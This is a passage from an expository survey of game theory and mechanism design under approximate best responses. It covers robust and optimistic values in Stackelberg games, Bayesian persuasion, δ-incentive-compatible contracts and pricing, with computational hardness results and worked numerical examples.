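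The leader does not always need to make the desired reply the only near-optimal one. Gan and colleagues give a game in which the follower is indifferent between two replies at the leader's favourite action. With one choice of their parameters, the two replies give the leader 1 and 0.95, and excluding the worse one at δ = 0.1 would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.1. The best robust strategy is therefore to allow both replies, which guarantees the leader 0.95.

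### Restoring the average in a constrained problem

In persuasion, moving the posteriors may violate Bayes plausibility. Lin and Chen correct this by adding one more signal. They extend the line from the new average decision through the old one until it reaches the boundary of X at a point z. The extra signal uses the decision z, with just enough probability to restore the old average.

In the persuasion example, the classic scheme produces a posterior of 1/2 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 otherwise. Putting weight δ = 0.01 on certainty that the state is Good raises the posterior after "yes" to 0.505 and the average posterior from 0.3 to 0.303. The line from 0.303 through 0.3 reaches the boundary at 0, so an extra signal with posterior 0 and probability about 0.0099 restores the average. This lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.594, which is the robust value.

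The extra signal needs a probability of at most θ × diam(X)/dist(C, ∂X), and each time it occurs it can lower the principal's utility by up to 2B. Together, these bounds give the second term in K. If C is close to the boundary of X, there is little room on the far side, so the extra signal has to be more frequent. Lin and Chen compare 1/dist(C, ∂X) to a condition number, which in numerical analysis measures how strongly a small disturbance can affect a solution.

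In persuasion, the distance is small when some state is unlikely. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a purchase in one state, 0 in a second and −1 in a third, with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The seller earns 1 from any sale. Without information the buyer is indifferent, so U* = 1, and G is also 1. With slack δ, the seller can count on a sale only if the buyer expects to gain more than δ. The buyer's total expected gain from purchases is at most 0.01. At δ = 0.01 the seller can still guarantee almost 0.99 by withholding the offer most of the time in the bad state. At δ = 0.02 it can guarantee only 0.5, because a sale made with probability q requires a total expected gain of more than 0.02q. The bounds of Lin and Chen apply up to δ = 0.01 here.

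### Where the square root comes from

If an agent loses at most δ on average, then for any Δ > 0, it takes an action more than Δ worse than the best with probability at most δ/Δ.

Lin and Chen use this to compare the two kinds of slack. Take an agent with average slack δ, and redistribute the probability of all its mistakes larger than Δ over the actions that it takes within Δ of the best. (If it takes none after some signal, let it best respond there.) This changes the principal's payoff by at most 2Bδ/Δ. The agent now randomises only among actions that per-signal slack Δ would allow, and randomising among them cannot be worse for the principal than always taking the worst one. Therefore

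average robust value at δ ≥ per-signal robust value at Δ − 2Bδ/Δ

Inserting the linear bound for per-signal slack gives a total loss of at most

KΔ/G + 2Bδ/Δ

The first term is what the principal gives up to protect against mistakes up to size Δ, and the second is the loss from larger ones. Raising Δ increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at Δ = √(2BGδ/K), where it is 2√(2BKδ/G). Both the threshold Δ and the probability δ/Δ are then of order √δ.

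The tax game follows the same pattern. If the office audits at a rate p above 1/4, each evasion costs the taxpayer 4p − 1, so the taxpayer can evade with probability δ/(4p − 1). The office's worst-case payoff is

1 − 0.4p − δ/(4p − 1)

which is largest when 4p − 1 = √(10δ). The average robust value is therefore 0.9 − 0.2√(10δ). With δ = 0.001, the taxpayer evades one time in a hundred, losing 0.1 each time, and the office gets 0.88. Under per-signal slack of the same size it could guarantee almost 0.8999.

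The optimistic value has no such term because the principal gains little from a favourable mistake if the agent loses little by it. If the agent loses d by choosing an action, the principal could have made that action an exact best response by moving its decision by a fraction of at most d/G. The principal therefore gains at most Kd/G from the mistake compared with a strategy that needs no mistake. It can gain more from larger mistakes, but the agent has to make them less often, and the average gain is still at most Kδ/G. Near a tie, the agent may lose almost nothing by a harmful mistake, but the principal may lose as much as 2B.

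### The robust value as the slack grows

Gan and colleagues also study how the per-signal robust value changes over the whole range of δ in Stackelberg games. The value never increases as δ grows, and it never falls below the leader's maximin value, which is the most the leader can guarantee if the follower may take any action. If the gap is positive, the robust value approaches U* as δ approaches 0.

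The curve has no jumps below the gap G. Suppose δ < δ′ < G, and let a be the follower's best response to the best robust strategy for δ. The leader can mix into that strategy, with weight w = (δ′ − δ)/(G − δ), another strategy at which a is better than every other action by at least G. Any action that was at least δ worse than a is now at least (1 − w)δ + wG = δ′ worse, so the larger slack adds no new approximate best responses. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader keeps at least a fraction 1 − w of its guarantee and loses at most w. The curve is therefore Lipschitz continuous (its slope is bounded) on any range of δ that stops short of G, but the bound on the slope grows without limit as δ approaches G.

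With two leader actions, the curve is convex below the gap, so additional slack lowers the value by less as δ grows. With three, the curve may be neither convex nor concave. In one instance of a game by Gan and colleagues, with G = 0.4, the robust value stays at 1 up to δ = 0.1, falls linearly to 0.6 at δ = 0.3, and then stays there.

Beyond the gap the value can drop suddenly. In another of their games, the leader and the follower each choose one of five actions, and both earn 0 unless they choose the same one. With their parameter ε set to 0.01, the payoffs from a match are:

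| Action chosen by both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Follower's payoff | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 |

Here G = 0.01. If the leader plays action 1 with certainty, the follower loses 0.01 by not matching it, so the leader is guaranteed a payoff of 1 for δ up to 0.01 (under the strict definition of slack). For any larger δ, the follower may choose something else, and the leader does better by playing action 2. The robust value drops to 0.8 once δ exceeds 0.01, to 0.6 once it exceeds 0.02, and to 0.2 once it exceeds 0.04. The optimistic value is 1 throughout.

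These jumps matter if the leader must estimate payoffs from data. Gan and colleagues show that below the gap, the loss that no learning algorithm can rule out shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples. At or above the gap, in some games, every algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of losing 1/2 or more, however large T is.

### Without a positive gap

Both linear bounds can fail if the agent has a weakly dominated action, as two small cases show.

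In one case, the agent has an action that is always worse for it than its best action by η > 0, whatever the principal does. This action gives the principal 1, and the other gives it 0. An agent that best responds never takes the costly action, so U* = 0. With average slack, the agent can take it with probability δ/η, up to a maximum of 1:

average optimistic value = min(1, δ/η)

With per-signal slack, the optimistic value is 0 for δ < η and jumps to 1 at δ = η. If η = 0.001, a slack of 0.001 is enough to raise the principal's payoff from the worst possible to the best possible. No bound of the form U* + cδ holds with the same c for all such problems, since η may be arbitrarily small. The principal cannot get the same payoff if the agent best responds exactly, because no decision makes the costly action a best response. The robust values equal U* for every δ.

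In the other case, the agent has two actions that give it the same payoff, but one gives the principal 1 and the other 0. Gan and colleagues use a game of this kind in which the principal has only one strategy. Here G = 0 and U* = 1. The agent loses nothing by taking the action that gives the principal 0, so the robust value is 0 for every δ, including δ = 0. The optimistic value is 1.

The loss can also be partial. Gan and colleagues describe a game with U* = 1 in which two of the follower's three actions always give the follower equal utility. For slack up to 1/2, the leader can guarantee 1/2, but only by playing an action that is neither its classic optimum nor its maximin strategy, both of which guarantee only 1/4.

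A positive gap is sufficient but not necessary for the robust value to approach U*. In a Stackelberg game, the proof of the robust bound uses only the margin of the action the follower takes at the classic optimum. If the leader can make that action strictly best, the bound holds even if another action is dominated. The optimistic bound requires a margin for every action, because the follower could mistakenly choose any of them in the leader's favour.

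### What remains as the slack vanishes

If the constraint set C is closed, the optimistic value tends to U* as δ goes to 0, even without a gap. The proof uses compactness. Take slacks δₙ that tend to 0, and let πₙ and ρₙ be a strategy and a reply that attain the average optimistic value at δₙ. There are finitely many signals and actions, and the decisions lie in a compact set, so some subsequence of these pairs converges to a pair (π, ρ). The agent's loss is continuous in the pair and at most δₙ along the sequence, so it is 0 in the limit. The reply ρ is therefore an exact best response to π, and U(π, ρ) is at most U*. The principal's payoff is also continuous, so the optimistic values along the subsequence converge to U(π, ρ). They are never below U*, so their limit is U*. The per-signal optimistic value lies between U* and the average one, so it has the same limit.

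As δ shrinks, the robust value tends to the zero-slack robust value. By compactness, the worst near-optimal reply to a fixed strategy π approaches an exact best response, possibly the one that is worst for the principal. The guarantee from π therefore rises towards what π earns when the agent breaks ties against the principal, and taking the supremum over all strategies gives the limit. This limit is below U* whenever the principal cannot avoid harmful ties with little loss of utility. With the two identical actions, the robust value stays at 0.

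Compactness does not determine how fast the optimistic value converges. In the case with the costly action, the average optimistic value is δ/η for small δ, so it exceeds U* by less than 0.01 only if δ is below η/100. A principal that does not know η cannot tell from the slack alone whether the optimistic value is close to U*.

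## Computing the two objectives

Suppose a game's payoff tables list every combination of actions, or of states and actions in persuasion. Let n be the number of agent actions and m the number of leader actions or states. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in m and n. The optimistic value can be computed efficiently, but the robust value under per-signal slack is hard to compute.

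### One linear program per agent action

A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. *Responding to Promises* (2024) describes the usual method for finding the classic optimum of a Stackelberg game. The method solves one linear program for each of the follower's n actions, finding the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response. The leader then takes the best of the n results. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2018) credits the polynomial-time algorithm to Conitzer and Sandholm (2006).

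For the optimistic value with per-signal slack, it is enough to relax each incentive constraint by δ. For each follower action a, solve

maximise u(x, a) over x in X, subject to v(x, a) ≥ v(x, a′) − δ for every other action a′

The optimistic value is the largest of the n results. The other near-optimal replies do not matter, because the follower picks the one the leader prefers.

In the tax game with δ = 0.1, the program for honest filing maximises 1 − 0.4p subject to 0 ≥ (1 − 4p) − 0.1. The solution is p = 0.225, which earns the office 0.91. The program for evasion maximises −0.4p, and its solution is p = 0, which earns the office 0. The optimistic value is the larger of the two payoffs, 0.91.

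### One program for signals and average slack

With signals and average slack, a single linear program is enough. In persuasion, let q(ω, a) be the probability that the state is ω and the sender recommends action a. Let ℓ(a) be the receiver's expected loss from following recommendation a, weighted by how often the sender makes it. The program is

maximise Σ over ω and a of q(ω, a) u(ω, a)

subject to

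- Σ over ω of q(ω, a) [v(ω, a′) − v(ω, a)] ≤ ℓ(a), for every pair of actions a and a′
- Σ over a of ℓ(a) ≤ δ
- Σ over a of q(ω, a) = μ₀(ω), for every state ω
- q(ω, a) ≥ 0, for every ω and a

The first constraint makes ℓ(a) at least as large as what the receiver could gain by switching from a to any other action. The second caps the total loss, and the third enforces Bayes plausibility. The program has mn + n variables and about n² + m constraints, not counting the sign constraints.

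The same program works for a Stackelberg game if ω stands for the leader's action. The leader chooses the probabilities of its own actions, so the third constraint only requires all the q(ω, a) to sum to 1. Per-signal slack replaces the overall budget with a separate limit on each ℓ(a), which may be at most δ times the probability of recommending a.

In the example with the Good and Bad states and δ = 0.01, the solution recommends buying with q(Good, a) = 0.3 and q(Bad, a) = 0.31. This uses all the slack δ allows and earns the sender 0.61, as found earlier. Because δ appears only as the limit in one constraint, the average optimistic value is concave in δ, so each equal increase in δ adds no more to the principal's value than the one before.

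The size of these programs grows with the payoff tables, which may be exponentially large if, for instance, a leader chooses among all possible patrol routes. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (2019) cites a proof that the classic optimum can then be NP-hard to compute, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. The optimistic value is then hard to compute too, since it equals the classic optimum at δ = 0.

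Private information can also make the problem computationally hard. Gan and colleagues, in their work on generalised principal-agent problems, show that if the follower has a hidden type, even approximating the best single commitment is NP-hard. The problem can again be solved in polynomial time if the leader may randomise over commitments based on the type the follower reports.

The programs also need linear payoffs. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* proves that even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard to compute when players are risk-averse. In persuasion, hardness can depend on the input format. The hardness result in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) applies when the receiver's attitude to risk is described compactly, but not when it is listed in an explicit table.

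### Why recommendations suffice for one objective and not the other

The program above has only one signal per action. The principal could use more, but this would not increase the principal's optimal payoff under the optimistic objective. As in the proof of the optimistic bound, the principal can first split any signal after which the agent randomises. If two signals then lead to the same action a, the principal can merge them into one. By linearity, the principal's payoff stays the same.

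After the merger, the agent's loss from taking *a* is at most the average of the two earlier losses, because the agent must now choose one alternative for both signals instead of a separate one for each. The action *a* therefore stays within the slack under either definition. This is a version of the revelation principle, which allows a principal to consider only strategies that recommend an action the agent is willing to take.

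Under the robust objective with per-signal slack, reducing the agent's losses can hurt the principal, because a harmful action whose loss used to exceed the slack may now fall within it. Yang and Zhang construct an example in which the receiver (the agent) has two actions, 0 and 1. States 0 and 1 each have probability 0.49, and in these states both players earn 1 if the action matches the state. In a third state, with probability 0.02, both earn 0 whatever the receiver does. The slack is 1, and the receiver may take an action only if its loss is strictly less than 1.

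A receiver who is certain of state 0 would lose 1 by taking action 1, so it takes action 0. If it is even slightly unsure, its expected loss falls below 1 and it may take action 1. A sender who reveals the state with three signals earns 0.98. If the sender has only two signals and uses the same one for state 0 and the third state, the receiver may choose wrongly whenever it sees that signal. The sender then earns only 0.49, which is the most it can earn with two signals.

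Yang and Zhang prove that the sender can still safely merge two signals if they have the same best action and the same set of near-optimal actions. The merger leaves that set unchanged, and the receiver has to choose one harmful reply for both signals instead of one for each. But with n actions there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of a best action and a set that contains it, so the sender may need exponentially many signals.

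### Why the robust value is hard in Stackelberg games

Sets of replies cause the same difficulty in a Stackelberg game without signals. Gan and colleagues use linear programs for each set of near-optimal replies to prove that an optimal robust strategy exists. The same method computes the exact robust value in time 2ⁿ times a polynomial in m and n, so it is practical only if the follower has few actions.

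*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) notes that with a single follower who best responds exactly, linear programming gives efficient algorithms for both favourable and unfavourable ties. Planning for unfavourable ties therefore does not by itself make the problem hard. At zero slack, the leader can usually break a tie by changing its strategy slightly. With positive slack, several replies can be near-optimal over a whole region of strategies, and the leader must decide which to exclude.

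Gan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a strategy whose guarantee is within 1/(2n) of the robust value. They start from the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete. The input is a set with 3k elements and a list of three-element subsets of it. The question is whether k of these subsets together contain every element exactly once.

In the corresponding game, the leader has one action for each subset and plays subset j with probability xⱼ. The follower has these actions:

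- Action a always gives the follower 1 and the leader 1/k. No action ever gives the follower more than 1, so a is always a best response.
- For each subset j there is an action bⱼ, which gives the leader xⱼ. It comes within the slack as soon as xⱼ exceeds a tiny threshold.
- For each element i there is an action cᵢ, which gives the leader 0. It is within the slack unless the subsets containing i have a total probability of almost 1/k or more.

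If there is an exact cover, the leader can guarantee 1/k by playing each of the cover's k subsets with probability 1/k. Every cᵢ then falls outside the slack, and every bⱼ within the slack gives the leader 1/k.

Now suppose the leader can guarantee noticeably more than 1/(2k). Then it must exclude every cᵢ, so each element needs a total probability of almost 1/k. Since every subset has three elements, the totals of the 3k elements sum to 3, so none can be much above 1/k. Because of the actions bⱼ, any subset the leader plays with probability above the tiny threshold must have probability above 1/(2k). Two such subsets cannot share an element, because that element's total would be too high. These subsets therefore form an exact cover.

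So the robust value is 1/k if there is an exact cover and at most about half that if there is none. A good enough approximation would distinguish the two cases and so solve the exact cover problem.

The optimistic value of the same game is 1 for any list of subsets, because the leader can play one subset j with certainty, and bⱼ then gives both players 1.

In these games action a is never worse for the follower than any other action, so the inducibility gap is not positive. When the gap G is larger than δ, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets within δ/G of the robust value. It computes the classic optimum and mixes in a strategy that favours the desired reply, as in the proof of the robust bound. The hard cases have a small gap and a comparatively large slack.

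### Approximation and the open gap

Gan and colleagues also give an approximation algorithm for any fixed error ε that works without a positive gap. It runs in time of about m^(log(2n)/(2ε²)), which is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the size of the game.

The algorithm uses a grid of strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/K, where K is log(2n)/(2ε²), rounded up. For every mixed strategy, some grid strategy gives the leader a payoff within ε of the original's against every follower action. The leader cannot just play the best grid strategy, because a small change in strategy may alter which actions are near-optimal for the follower. For a given grid strategy and target payoff, the algorithm therefore lists the follower actions that would give the leader less than the target. It then solves linear programs to check whether there is a nearby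 strategy at which none of these actions is near-optimal.

The grid search is mainly of theoretical interest. With 100 actions for each player and ε = 0.1, K is 265 and the grid has about 10⁹¹ strategies. The exact algorithm would be faster because it would consider only about 10³⁰ sets of replies, but it would still be far too slow.

The hardness result applies to an error of 1/(2n), which shrinks as the game grows, so it does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed error such as 0.01.

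The hardness results for the robust value assume only that P ≠ NP, which is unproven, and they rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. P ≠ NP alone does not imply that an exact algorithm must take time exponential in n, although Gan and colleagues took NP-hardness as a sign that it must.

The gap still appears to be open, as work from 2025 and 2026 addresses related problems. For example, *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) shows that robust contracts can be computed efficiently.

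### Persuasion with few states or few actions

Yang and Zhang compute the exact robust value in persuasion by solving a single linear program with a signal for each combination of a best action and a set of near-optimal actions. The program's size is of order 2ⁿ × mn, so the method is efficient if the receiver has few actions.

If there are few states, most combinations never occur. The boundaries between combinations are at most 2n² hyperplanes in the space of beliefs, and they create relatively few regions when the dimension is low. With two states and 20 actions, for example, beliefs lie on a line, and at most 800 points divide it into about 800 intervals, while the full list would have more than ten million combinations. To find the combinations that occur, the algorithm starts from the prior and changes one action at a time. These steps connect all the combinations that occur, so the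 algorithm finds every one. For a fixed number of states, the running time is polynomial in n.

When both numbers are large, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the exact value unless P = NP. Yang and Zhang prove this with a version of the subset sum problem, which asks whether some half of the integers in a list that sums to 0 also sums to 0. Their theorem doesn't rule out a fast approximation, but their best approximation scheme, which uses a similar grid of beliefs, takes quasi-polynomial time.

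### The robust value under average slack

All of these hardness results assume per-signal slack. Lin and Chen do not study computation, but with their definition of average slack the robust value turns out to be easy to approximate. For a fixed strategy, the worst reply solves a linear program with a single budget δ. By linear programming duality, a price λ ≥ 0 on the agent's losses can replace the budget. If a\* is the agent's best action after signal s, that signal then contributes

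min over a of [ u(xₛ, a) + λ (v(xₛ, a\*) − v(xₛ, a)) ]

to the principal's guarantee. The guarantee is the average of these contributions minus λδ. It is valid for every λ, and exact for the best one.

For a given λ, the contribution is a minimum of linear functions as long as a\* stays the same. Merging signals with the same best action therefore cannot lower the guarantee, so one signal per action is again enough. With per-signal slack, a merger can suddenly admit a harmful reply because each mistake is either allowed or forbidden, whereas here the penalty for each mistake changes gradually.

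A linear program finds the best strategy for each λ, so only λ remains to be searched. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, trying values of λ from 0 to 1/δ in steps of ε gives the robust value to within ε, which takes about 1/(δε) linear programs. In the tax game with δ = 0.1, the best guarantee for each λ of at least 1/3 is 0.9 − 0.1λ − 0.1/λ. It is largest at λ = 1, where it equals the average robust value of 0.70.

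## Approximate incentive compatibility in contracts and prices

Research on contracts and auctions has long used the optimistic objective under another name. A contract or mechanism is called δ-incentive-compatible (δ-IC) if no alternative is better for the agent, by more than δ, than the behaviour the designer wants. A designer who looks for the most profitable δ-IC contract or mechanism is computing the per-signal optimistic value, because choosing the agent's action under this constraint is equivalent to having the agent choose the near-optimal action that the designer likes best.

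### δ-IC contracts

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, define the notion for an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. Action i costs the agent cᵢ, earns the principal an expected reward Rᵢ and brings the agent an expected payment pᵢ. It is δ-IC if

pᵢ − cᵢ ≥ pⱼ − cⱼ − δ, for every other action j

Expected rewards are at most 1, so that a given δ means the same in every problem. If several actions are δ-IC, the agent takes the one that earns the principal the most. Dütting and colleagues call this their tie-breaking assumption, although the actions need not give the agent the same expected utility when δ > 0.

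Suppose a sale in the salesperson example is worth 1 instead of 10. Hard work then costs 0.1 and raises the chance of a sale from 0.2 to 0.7. Exact incentives require a bonus of 0.2, which leaves the firm 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. With δ = 0.01, a bonus of 0.18 is enough to make hard work an approximate best response, because it leaves the salesperson only 0.01 worse off than not working hard. The firm then earns 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.574 if the salesperson works hard and 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.164 if not.

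Dütting and colleagues also prove that for any action and any δ > 0, some contract makes that action δ-IC. Their proof uses a variant in which the slack is a fraction δ of the payment, and the result can fail if the slack is a fixed amount. Suppose two actions lead to the same outcomes but one costs the agent 0.5 more. With a fixed slack of 0.1, no contract makes the costlier action acceptable, because both actions always earn the same payment. With a slack of 10 per cent of the payment, a payment of 5 makes it acceptable, but that is far more than any action can earn the principal.

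### Contracts with exponentially many outcomes

If a table lists every outcome, finding the best contract takes one linear program per action, with or without slack. Dütting and colleagues study problems in which such a table would be too long. In their setting, an agent sells m products, and each sells independently with a probability that depends on the agent's action. An outcome is the set of products sold, so 30 products give about a billion outcomes, and a contract may set a different payment for each outcome.

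An optimal contract needs to pay for at most n − 1 of these outcomes, where n is the number of actions. The principal wants to pay for outcomes that are good evidence of the intended action, meaning that they are much less likely under a suitable mixture of the other actions. But finding the best such outcome is NP-hard even with three actions.

For any fixed number of actions, however, an algorithm can find an outcome whose likelihood ratio is within a factor of 1 + δ of the best, in time polynomial in m and 1/δ. Dütting and colleagues build a contract from such outcomes, arranging the calculation so that the approximation error weakens the agent's incentives and does not raise the payment. The resulting contract is δ-IC and gives the principal a payoff of at least U*. It need not be the best δ-IC contract, which is also NP-hard to find, so the payoff lies between U* and the optimistic value.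 The slack serves mainly to make the computation feasible, but the promised payoff still depends on the agent taking the recommended action.

With many actions, slack no longer helps enough. For δ up to 1/400, it is NP-hard to find a δ-IC contract that earns more than 65 per cent of U*. For any smaller constant fraction the problem is still NP-hard if δ is small enough. The proof starts from a two-action problem with a small parameter ε:

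| | Chance of a sale worth 1/ε | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | ε | 0 |
| Effort | 1 | 1/ε − 2 + ε |

Effort creates a surplus of 2 − ε, but a principal who can only pay for the sale gets 1, whether or not it induces effort. To get more, it needs better evidence of effort. Dütting and colleagues add worthless products whose sales could provide this evidence, and replace "no effort" with lazy actions, one for each clause of a logical formula. A set of worthless products corresponds to a true/false assignment to the formula's variables. If the assignment satisfies a lazy action's clause, that action never produces the set.

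If some assignment satisfies the formula, a sale of the corresponding set of products proves effort, so the principal pays only when that set sells and keeps the entire surplus. If every assignment leaves close to an eighth of the clauses unsatisfied, each set is almost as likely to sell under the average lazy action as under effort. The worthless products are then nearly useless as evidence of effort, and the principal gets little more than half the surplus. Distinguishing between these two kinds of formula is NP-hard.

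Larger slack makes simple contracts useful. A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of the reward. For any δ > 0 and any γ between 0 and 1, Dütting and colleagues show that some δ-IC linear contract earns the principal at least a fraction

(1 − γ) / (⌈log(1/γ)/log(1 + δ)⌉ + 1)

of the largest possible surplus, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With δ = 0.1, the best choice of γ guarantees about 6 per cent. That is little, but it does not depend on the number of actions. With exact incentives, the share that linear contracts can guarantee falls to 1/n.

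Approximate incentive compatibility (IC) also arises when the principal estimates the outcome probabilities from samples. Dütting and colleagues assume the estimates are within a fraction ε of the true probabilities and compute the best 2ε-IC contract for the estimates. Under the true probabilities, this contract is 4ε-IC, and it earns at least U* − 5ε if the agent takes the intended action.

### Restoring exact incentives by sharing profit

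A principal who does not want to rely on that can convert a δ-IC contract into one that works with exact best responses. The conversion gives the agent a share θ of the principal's profit. Where the old contract paid p for an outcome worth r, the new one pays

p + θ(r − p) = (1 − θ)p + θr

Let Πᵢ = Rᵢ − pᵢ be the principal's expected profit from action i under the old contract. Suppose that i was the intended action and that the agent's best response to the new contract is j. Then

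- pⱼ − cⱼ + θΠⱼ ≥ pᵢ − cᵢ + θΠᵢ, because j is now the best action
- pᵢ − cᵢ ≥ pⱼ − cⱼ − δ, because i was δ-IC

Adding the two gives Πⱼ ≥ Πᵢ − δ/θ. The agent may abandon the intended action, but only for one that is almost as profitable. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − θ of the profit, so it earns at least (1 − θ)(Πᵢ − δ/θ). Dütting and colleagues set θ = √δ, which guarantees

(1 − √δ)Πᵢ − (√δ − δ)

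For the salesperson with δ = 0.01, θ is 0.1 and the bonus rises from 0.18 to 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.262. Hard work is now strictly better for the salesperson, and the firm earns 0.7 × 0.738 = 0.517. The formula guarantees only 0.427 because it allows for a switch to a less profitable action, which does not happen here. A share of 2.4 per cent would be enough to raise the bonus to 0.2, but a principal would have to know the agent's alternatives to work that out.

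Since Πᵢ is at most 1, the conversion loses at most 2√δ − δ. The optimistic value of a contract problem therefore exceeds U* by at most that much, even if the inducibility gap is zero. Choosing θ = √(δ/Πᵢ) instead gives a slightly better bound:

optimistic value ≤ (√U* + √δ)²

Part of the loss must be additive. For each δ up to 1/2, Dütting and colleagues give a two-action example in which a δ-IC contract earns at least a third more than any exactly IC contract. But with rewards scaled to at most 1, U* in these examples is only δ/(1 + δ), so the difference is about δ/3, which is too small to show that a loss of order √δ can occur.

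A problem with continuously adjustable effort does show it. Suppose the agent chooses the probability e of a success worth 1, at a cost of e²/2. With a bonus of t, the agent's payoff te − e²/2 is highest at e = t, so U* is the maximum of t(1 − t), which is 1/4. Deviating from the best effort by d costs the agent only d²/2. An agent with slack δ may therefore work harder by √(2δ), and the optimistic value is the maximum of (1 − t)(t + √(2δ)):

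optimistic value = ((1 + √(2δ))/2)²

With δ = 0.001 this is 0.273, a gain of 0.023 from a slack of 0.001. The upper bound above is 0.283.

Neighbouring effort levels are almost equally good for the agent, so the linear bound for finite problems does not apply. If effort comes in steps of 1/N, the inducibility gap is 1/(2N²), which goes to zero as N grows.

### Robust contracts without an inducibility gap

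Sharing profit also protects the principal against harmful mistakes. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* starts from an optimal exact contract, adds a share of √δ, and lets the agent choose the near-optimal action that is worst for the principal. The intended action was exactly optimal before, and the agent's reply is within δ of the best now. The two inequalities change places as the source of δ, but their sum is the same. The paper thus obtains

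robust value ≥ U* − 2√δ + δ

In a Stackelberg game, protection of this kind requires a gap, because the leader has to make a chosen reply better than all the others. A contract only has to make the agent care a little about the principal's profit. Replies that lower the profit a lot then reduce the agent's utility by more than δ, and the remaining ones do little harm. A share of the reward easily separates two actions with the same cost and different rewards, whereas a Stackelberg follower might be indifferent between them whatever the leader does. If two actions lead to the same outcomes, no payment can separate them, but the principal earns the same from both.

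In the salesperson example, the linear bound of Lin and Chen weakens as the gap shrinks. With bonuses of at most 1 and only the two effort levels, the gap is 0.4, and the bound puts the robust value within 0.01/0.4 = 0.025 of U*. If the salesperson can also stay at home and sell nothing, the gap falls to 0.029, because staying at home differs little from making no effort at work. The linear bound then allows a loss of 0.35, while the bound without a gap stays at 0.19. The actual loss is 0.014 in both cases. The firm raises the bonus to 0.22, which makes hard work better for the salesperson by 0.01, and earns 0.546.

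An upper bound follows from the agent's freedom to walk away. The paper assumes that some action costs nothing and earns the principal nothing. If the principal is to be sure of any profit, this action has to be more than marginally worse than the best one, so the agent's payoff must be at least δ. The principal gets at most what is left:

robust value ≤ max(0, SW − δ)

where SW is the largest surplus Rᵢ − cᵢ that any action creates. The bound is exact if the agent can produce a success worth 1 at no cost. Under exact best responses with favourable ties the principal pays nothing and earns 1. Under the robust objective it has to pay δ and earns 1 − δ.

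The lower bound is also close to tight. Suppose the agent can choose any success probability from 0 to 1 at no cost, so U* = 1. With a bonus of t, an agent with slack δ can reduce the probability to 1 − δ/t, which leaves the principal (1 − t)(1 − δ/t). The best bonus is √δ, and the principal then earns (1 − √δ)² = 1 − 2√δ + δ, which is 0.81 when δ = 0.01. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* constructs problems with 2n + 1 actions in which the robust value is within √δ/n of the bound.

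As δ grows, the robust value falls continuously from U* towards 0, whereas in Stackelberg games it can jump once δ exceeds the gap. Increasing the slack from δ to δ + ε lowers the value by at most 2√ε, which again follows from adding a share of the reward to the agent's payment.

The algorithm for the best robust contract uses the fact that payments only move money between the principal and the agent. It first guesses the agent's best action a\* and the near-optimal action b that is worst for the principal. It then maximises the principal's profit from b, subject to the condition that every action a is either at least δ worse for the agent than a\* or no worse for the principal than b. A linear program cannot handle either-or conditions directly, and with n of them there could be 2ⁿ combinations.

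Both parts of the condition, however, put a ceiling on the same quantity, the expected payment for a. It is enough to respect the higher ceiling, and which one is higher depends only on whether the surplus from a exceeds

(agent's payoff from a\*) + (principal's payoff from b) − δ

Because this threshold is the same for every action, the algorithm can sort the actions by surplus and try only n + 1 cases for each guess, or n²(n + 1) linear programs in all. With 20 actions, that makes 8,400 programs instead of about a million sets of replies. In a Stackelberg game the sum of the two players' payoffs changes with the leader's strategy, so no such ordering exists.

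A principal who does not know the agent's costs and probabilities can learn a good robust contract by trial and error. In the same paper, the principal does this by choosing from a grid of contracts with a standard algorithm for repeated choice under uncertainty. Over T rounds with m possible outcomes, the total shortfall is of order T^(1 − 1/(2(m+1))), up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall therefore shrinks like T^(−1/6) with two outcomes but only like T^(−1/22) with ten. Ignoring constants, after a million rounds it is 0.1 with two outcomes and 0.53 with ten.

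### Selling to a buyer with a private value

Pricing adds private information. Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, consider a seller with one item and one buyer. The buyer knows its value v for the item, and the seller knows only the distribution of v. The seller offers a menu in which the option meant for value v gives the buyer the item with probability x(v) for a payment of t(v). It maximises expected revenue subject to two conditions for every v and v′:

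- v x(v) − t(v) ≥ v x(v′) − t(v′) − δ
- v x(v) − t(v) ≥ 0

The buyer may lose up to δ by choosing the wrong option but never pays more than the option is worth to it. Balseiro and colleagues state that the buyer picks the near-optimal reply most favourable to the seller, so the seller in effect chooses the reply along with the menu. By their account, earlier work had used approximate incentive compatibility to make hard design problems tractable or had measured how far existing mechanisms were from exact incentive compatibility, and they were the first to ask how much a seller can gain from the approximation.

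When the buyer best responds exactly, posting a single price is optimal for the seller. If values are uniform on [0, 1], a price of p earns p(1 − p), so the best price is 1/2 and U* = 0.25.

If every option must either sell the item for certain or not at all, the best mechanism with slack has two floors. A buyer who reports a value below the lower floor r gets nothing. A buyer who reports a value between r and r + δ gets the item and pays the reported value, and a buyer who reports more pays r + δ. Every buyer who gets the item could have had it for r, but truthful reporting costs at most δ more. Some online advertising exchanges have used floors of this type. In the uniform case the best lower floor is (1 − δ)/2, and the revenue is

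1/4 + δ/2 − δ²/4

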